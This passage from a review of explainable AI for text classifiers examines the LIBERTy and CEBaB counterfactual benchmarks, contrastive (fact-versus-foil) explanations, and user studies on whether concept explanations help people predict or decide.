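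An editor who changes only the gender words in the application above is testing whether the classifier prefers men. LIBERTy counts this edit as an error because its reference also includes the master's degree and the certificate. No editor could know the equation that links gender to education. Matching has an easier task because the men's applications in the dataset already contain better degrees.

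Toker and colleagues tried telling the editor which concepts might change as a result of an edit. They write that this prompt worked best of the four they compared on CVs, but in their own figures, a prompt that listed all the concepts and let the model decide what to adjust had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). Even with that prompt, edits would have done far worse than the fine-tuned encoder.

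Missing knowledge of the equations can't be the whole explanation, because edits did worst on disease detection, where the symptoms hardly influence each other. The only links are from light sensitivity and nasal congestion to headache. Changing any of the remaining five symptoms affects no other symptom in the causal model, so an editor doesn't need to know the equations. Yet the edits had an order-faithfulness of only 0.47 for DeBERTa.

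Differences in wording may be part of the explanation. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, while Gemini modifies the existing text. In one published example, GPT-4o was supposed to remove only slight weakness from a patient's symptoms, but it also rewrote several sentences about the patient's job and birdwatching. In another, where an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium, the new text adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. A classifier that scores the new version higher may be responding to these achievements, but LIBERTy attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic status.

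Yang and colleagues found that such incidental changes have a larger effect when more of the text changes. They paraphrased 100 medical cases without changing the meaning and asked Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in LIBERTy, whether the patient could manage at home. Its answer changed in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. One way to correct for this in LIBERTy would be to have GPT-4o write each text twice from the same concept values, with a slightly reworded prompt, and measure how much the classifier's output differs between the two.

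### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

Toker and colleagues also used LIBERTy to measure how strongly each classifier responds to a concept. For each text, they add up the absolute changes in the label probabilities, then average these sums over all texts. A score of 0.4 means that changing the concept moves an average of 0.2 of the probability from some labels to others. The last column gives the effect on the true label according to the equations.

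| Dataset and concept | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.350 | 0.421 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 | 0.484 |
| Violence: gender | 1.192 | 0.743 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 | 1.271 |
| Violence: age | 0.758 | 0.512 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 | 1.154 |
| CVs: race | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| CVs: gender | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.369 |
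| CVs: age | 0.613 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 | 0.913 |

The two prompted models generally respond less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned ones. Toker and colleagues suggest that the prompted models' developers trained them to ignore such attributes. The CV results partly support this explanation, since the prompt explicitly told GPT-4o to consider demographic information as well as qualifications.

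Other results don't fit the explanation that training against demographic bias affected the scores. GPT-4o's score for race in the violence dataset is higher than that of any fine-tuned classifier and higher than the true effect. Llama's scores in that dataset are low for all seven concepts, including department and seniority, ranging from 0.208 to 0.227. That training wouldn't produce such a uniform pattern. It looks more like a general reaction to reworded text, which doesn't cancel out when absolute changes are averaged.

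The scores also measure total effects, so they don't isolate a response to race or gender. In the violence dataset, the equations make a nurse's department depend on race, and GPT-4o responds strongly to department (1.203). Its high score for race may come mostly from nurses whose department changed along with their race. To find out whether GPT-4o treats nurses of different races differently, a researcher would have to change the race and keep the department fixed.

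The fine-tuned classifiers learned from data that follow the equations. Llama and GPT-4o were prompted without training on those data, so there is no reason to expect them to match the true effects. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

### Do the benchmarks test the choice of foil?

CEBaB and LIBERTy compare whole vectors of effects. Neither checks whether a method identifies the label that a concept helps to tell apart from the predicted one. A method can have a low error distance and still get this wrong, as in this invented example:

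| | Nurse | Physician | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the gender change | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| True probability after the change | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Probability according to the method | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

For "nurse", "physician" and "surgeon", in that order, the true effect is (−0.10, 0.10, 0) and the estimate is (−0.10, 0, 0.10). The error distance is 0.21, lower than any method's average on LIBERTy. But the change lowers the margin of "nurse" over "physician" by 1.10 and over "surgeon" by only 0.12, while the method estimates falls of 0.12 and 1.37. It therefore identifies "surgeon" as the foil when the correct foil is "physician".

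Order-faithfulness doesn't fill this gap, because it compares two concepts for the same label rather than two labels for the same concept. A better test would need only the existing text pairs. For each pair of labels, a researcher could compute the true change in the margin from the output probabilities and check whether the method gets the sign and approximate size of that change right.

A harder limitation is that star ratings, levels of violence and grades of applicants all have a natural order, so a concept that favours a higher label over a lower one will often do so for every pair. Only disease detection has unordered labels, and it has just three. The planted-word check by Jacovi and colleagues tested the choice of foil, but with words instead of abstract concepts. Neither benchmark tests automatically discovered concepts or classifiers built on concepts. Rountree and colleagues measure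 how much of the output's effect passes through the concepts in such classifiers, but not for text.

Yang and colleagues show how a named pair could be tested. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, and recorded the margin of "professor" over "nurse". They then swapped the gendered words and, as a control, paraphrased the original with a similar number of changes. For the larger model, changing male words to female ones lowered the margin by about 0.5. Individual margins varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that the swap changed the chosen label only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

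## Do these explanations match how people explain, and do they help?

An explanation can estimate a concept's effect accurately and still be useless to the reader. The case for comparing fact and foil rests on the claim that people explain by contrast. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that an explanation must be contrastive to mean anything to people. If so, contrastive explanations should resemble the ones people give and help people more. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly using explanations that highlight words.

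### Which words do people mark?

Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested whether explanations match how people explain. They gave crowd workers 100 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians from the Bias in Bios collection, told them each person's occupation, and asked them to mark the words that justified it. The question was either why the person was, say, a nurse, or why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people annotated each example, and a majority vote decided which words counted.

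People marked an average of 4 words when they were given a foil and 8 when they weren't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" when there was no foil but not when the foil was "physician", presumably because physicians also have medical degrees.

Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between the two versions of the question ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across occupations, about the same as between annotators who answered the same version. It was highest for dentists and lowest for physicians, whose biographies contain few telltale words. The researchers conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

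The kappa values are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Suppose people mark 8 words of a 60-word biography without a foil, and only 4 of those 8 with one. Kappa is then 0.63, even though the foil has removed half of the evidence. The results are therefore consistent with people choosing from the same words either way but dropping those that suit both labels when given a foil, as the theory predicts. The longer lists do suggest that people have no single foil in mind when nobody names one.

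### Do contrastive model explanations match people better?

Eberle and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, and used three standard methods to score the words of each text. For an ordinary explanation, they measured each word's influence on the fact's logit, and for a contrastive one, its influence on the margin between fact and foil. They compared the highest-scoring words with the words people had marked.

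Both kinds of explanation matched people's explanations about equally well. In the main comparison, which covered the middle-sized models and one scoring method, their agreement with people over all five occupations differed by at most 0.06. The two kinds also scored words similarly for RoBERTa (rank correlation 0.88 to 0.93) and GPT-2 (0.74 to 0.78), but less so for T5 (0.38 to 0.62). On film reviews labelled positive or negative, the correlation for RoBERTa was above 0.99.

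Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two labels, evidence for one is already evidence against the only alternative. Some algebra supports this. Each step of ordinary training changes the labels' output weights by amounts that sum to zero. If the weights also start near zero, the logits of all $K$ labels roughly sum to zero, and

$$z_a \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{b \neq a} (z_a - z_b)$$

With two labels, the logit is half the margin, so explaining either one ranks the words identically. With more labels, the logit reflects an average over all the foils, which can hide a word's effect on a single comparison. Suppose "surgery" adds 3 to the margin of "dentist" over "psychologist", 2 over "nurse" and 1 over "physician", but subtracts 2 from its margin over "surgeon". It then adds (3 + 2 + 1 − 2) / 5 = 0.8 to the logit of "dentist". In an ordinary explanation, "surgery" would count in favour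 of "dentist", although it counts against "dentist" when the foil is "surgeon".

Five labels leave only a little room for such differences. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a task with hundreds of closely related labels could give a different result.

### What carries over from words to concepts?

The argument about two labels also applies to concepts, because it is about logits and margins, regardless of what the explanation divides them among. An auditor of a two-label classifier therefore gains little by naming the foil.

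The finding about people is harder to apply to concepts, because annotators can't simply mark a concept such as politeness in the text, and the same marked word can stand for different concepts. Someone might mark "surgery" as a sign of medical work when explaining "surgeon" rather than "accountant", and as a sign of operating on patients when explaining "surgeon" rather than "physician". To find out whether a foil changes the concepts people cite, researchers would need to ask them to name concepts.

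An explanation can also match human explanations without accurately describing the classifier. The annotators marked no gendered words, but gendered words were among the models' top-scoring words, especially for nurses and surgeons. Leaving gender out would bring an explanation closer to the human one but make it less faithful to the model.

### Where contrast helped

People may find contrastive explanations useful even if they wouldn't produce them unprompted. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) tested this with GPT-2, which predicts the next word in a text. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary explanation tends to highlight the word just before the prediction, which mainly accounts for the grammar. Explaining why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and explaining why it predicted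 "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop".

Ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two possible next words GPT-2 gave a higher probability. They saw the start of the sentence, with highlighted words in most conditions. The study used 20 pairs of easily confused words and collected 4,000 answers, 800 for each condition. GPT-2 was wrong in half of the cases, so participants couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

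| Explanation | Correct answers (%) | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient-based | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient-based, with foil | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Removing words | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Removing words, with foil | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Naming the foil raised participants' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig report that both gains are statistically significant in a model that accounts for differences between participants and word pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the raw numbers, since a difference between two groups of 800 independent answers has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The clearest effect was on participants' opinions of explanations based on removing words. The share they called useful rose by 18 points.

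GPT-2 chooses among tens of thousands of words, so an average over all foils gives little information about any one of them. That may be why contrast changes explanations more for GPT-2 than for Eberle and colleagues' classifiers. There is also some evidence from outside language modelling that contrast helps people. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, the study that used people's most likely wrong answer as the foil, reports this benefit in its title, but it measured people's own skill, not their ability to predict a model.

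### Can people predict a classifier from its concepts?

Sun and colleagues ran such a test for text classifiers, with 24 participants, 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. Participants first classified each text themselves, then saw a concept explanation of the classifier's output and had to predict that output. The study compared four methods: COCKATIEL, ConceptSHAP, ProtoTEx (which compares a text with learned prototypes) and the study's own ECO-Concept, a classifier trained to use concepts that are understandable to a language model.

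| Explanation | Beer reviews, correct predictions (%) | News, correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 70.8 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7 | 83.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

All four methods improved participants' predictions, but the explanations may have revealed the answer. They showed how much each concept contributed to the classes for the same text whose label participants had to predict. Participants could often find the label by adding up the contributions, without learning anything about how the classifier treats other texts. The differences between the best methods are also tiny. Three people judged each text, so ECO-Concept's lead over COCKATIEL on beer reviews is one answer out of 60.

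### Language models in place of people

*ConSim* withholds explanations when it tests the reader, so they can't give away the answer. The reader is a language model, which makes it practical to compare thousands of settings. The reader first gets a description of the task and the most important concepts for each label. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each one, and predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would score about 50%.

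With real label names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions. The study suggests that the model ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself. When the study replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, though two other methods, including principal component analysis, ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but the study notes that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

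*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up by *ConSim*'s lead author and others, casts doubt on both versions of the test. Language models that saw only the task description and the real label names scored above 70% on several datasets. To score that high, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without seeing any of its predictions. Adding explanations raised scores slightly with three of the four language models and lowered them with Llama 3.1 8B.

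The quality of the concepts hardly seemed to matter either. For a choice between dentist, physician and surgeon, one method's main concept for "dentist" was a group of words like "scholarship" and "professor", which it listed as evidence against the label. Another method listed "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for it. The two methods led to the same average score, 71.2%.

Hiding the label names creates a different problem, because a high score in the anonymous test may only mean that the concepts reveal which label is which. The researchers added a mock explanation whose only concept for each label was the label's real name, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works.

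Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models' own knowledge was less useful. A foil should also matter most for these emotions. The language models in the follow-up had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so current frontier models might make better use of explanations.

### Do concepts lead to better decisions?

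Most users want to make a good decision, and predicting the classifier's output is at best a step towards that. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to judge whether each of ten emails was fraudulent. The model was wrong about two of the ten. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's label, and a third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply. A fourth group could also change the concepts and see how the label changed.

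People working alone were right 76% of the time. Seeing the model's label raised this to 81%, and seeing the concepts as well raised it to 83%, whether or not people could change them. The difference between 81% and 83% was not significant. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. This is the most encouraging result for concept explanations of text, although it only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

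The benefit also depends on how often the model is wrong. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 80% in this experiment, where the researchers fixed the error rate, but 92.3% on the full test set. People who overrule a model that accurate could easily lower their score.

Being able to change the concepts added nothing in the email task, and 36% of the people who could change them never did. It seemed more useful in a second study, where participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Those who changed the concepts were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw only the label, though they may also have been more motivated.

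Smaller studies are less encouraging. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave concept models to 12 skin specialists and 104 Blackjack players. Participants' choices moved closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and their trust was sometimes misplaced.

### Useful and faithful are separate properties

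None of these results shows that an explanation is faithful. In the email study, for example, the concepts could have helped by reminding people to look for time pressure, even if the model had given that concept no weight.

A faithful explanation can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation has to match both what the model did and what readers will infer from it. When a concept bottleneck has leakage, the number for a concept can be correct and still mislead readers, because they assume it reflects only that concept.

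Counterfactual simulation is one way to test both properties together. Participants see a text, the classifier's output and the explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the text. Knowing the original label isn't enough to predict the new one, and an explanation that misstates a concept's effect should lead to wrong predictions. The restaurant reviews that people edited for CEBaB could supply the pairs of original and edited texts. Some participants would need to make predictions without explanations, to show how well people can guess on their own.

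None of these studies tested whether concept explanations help more when they name a foil (an alternative label), but the same design could. Half of the participants would see how much each concept contributes to the predicted label, and the other half would see how much it contributes to that label's margin over the foil. Both groups would then predict whether an edit moves the classifier towards the foil. The task should have many similar labels.
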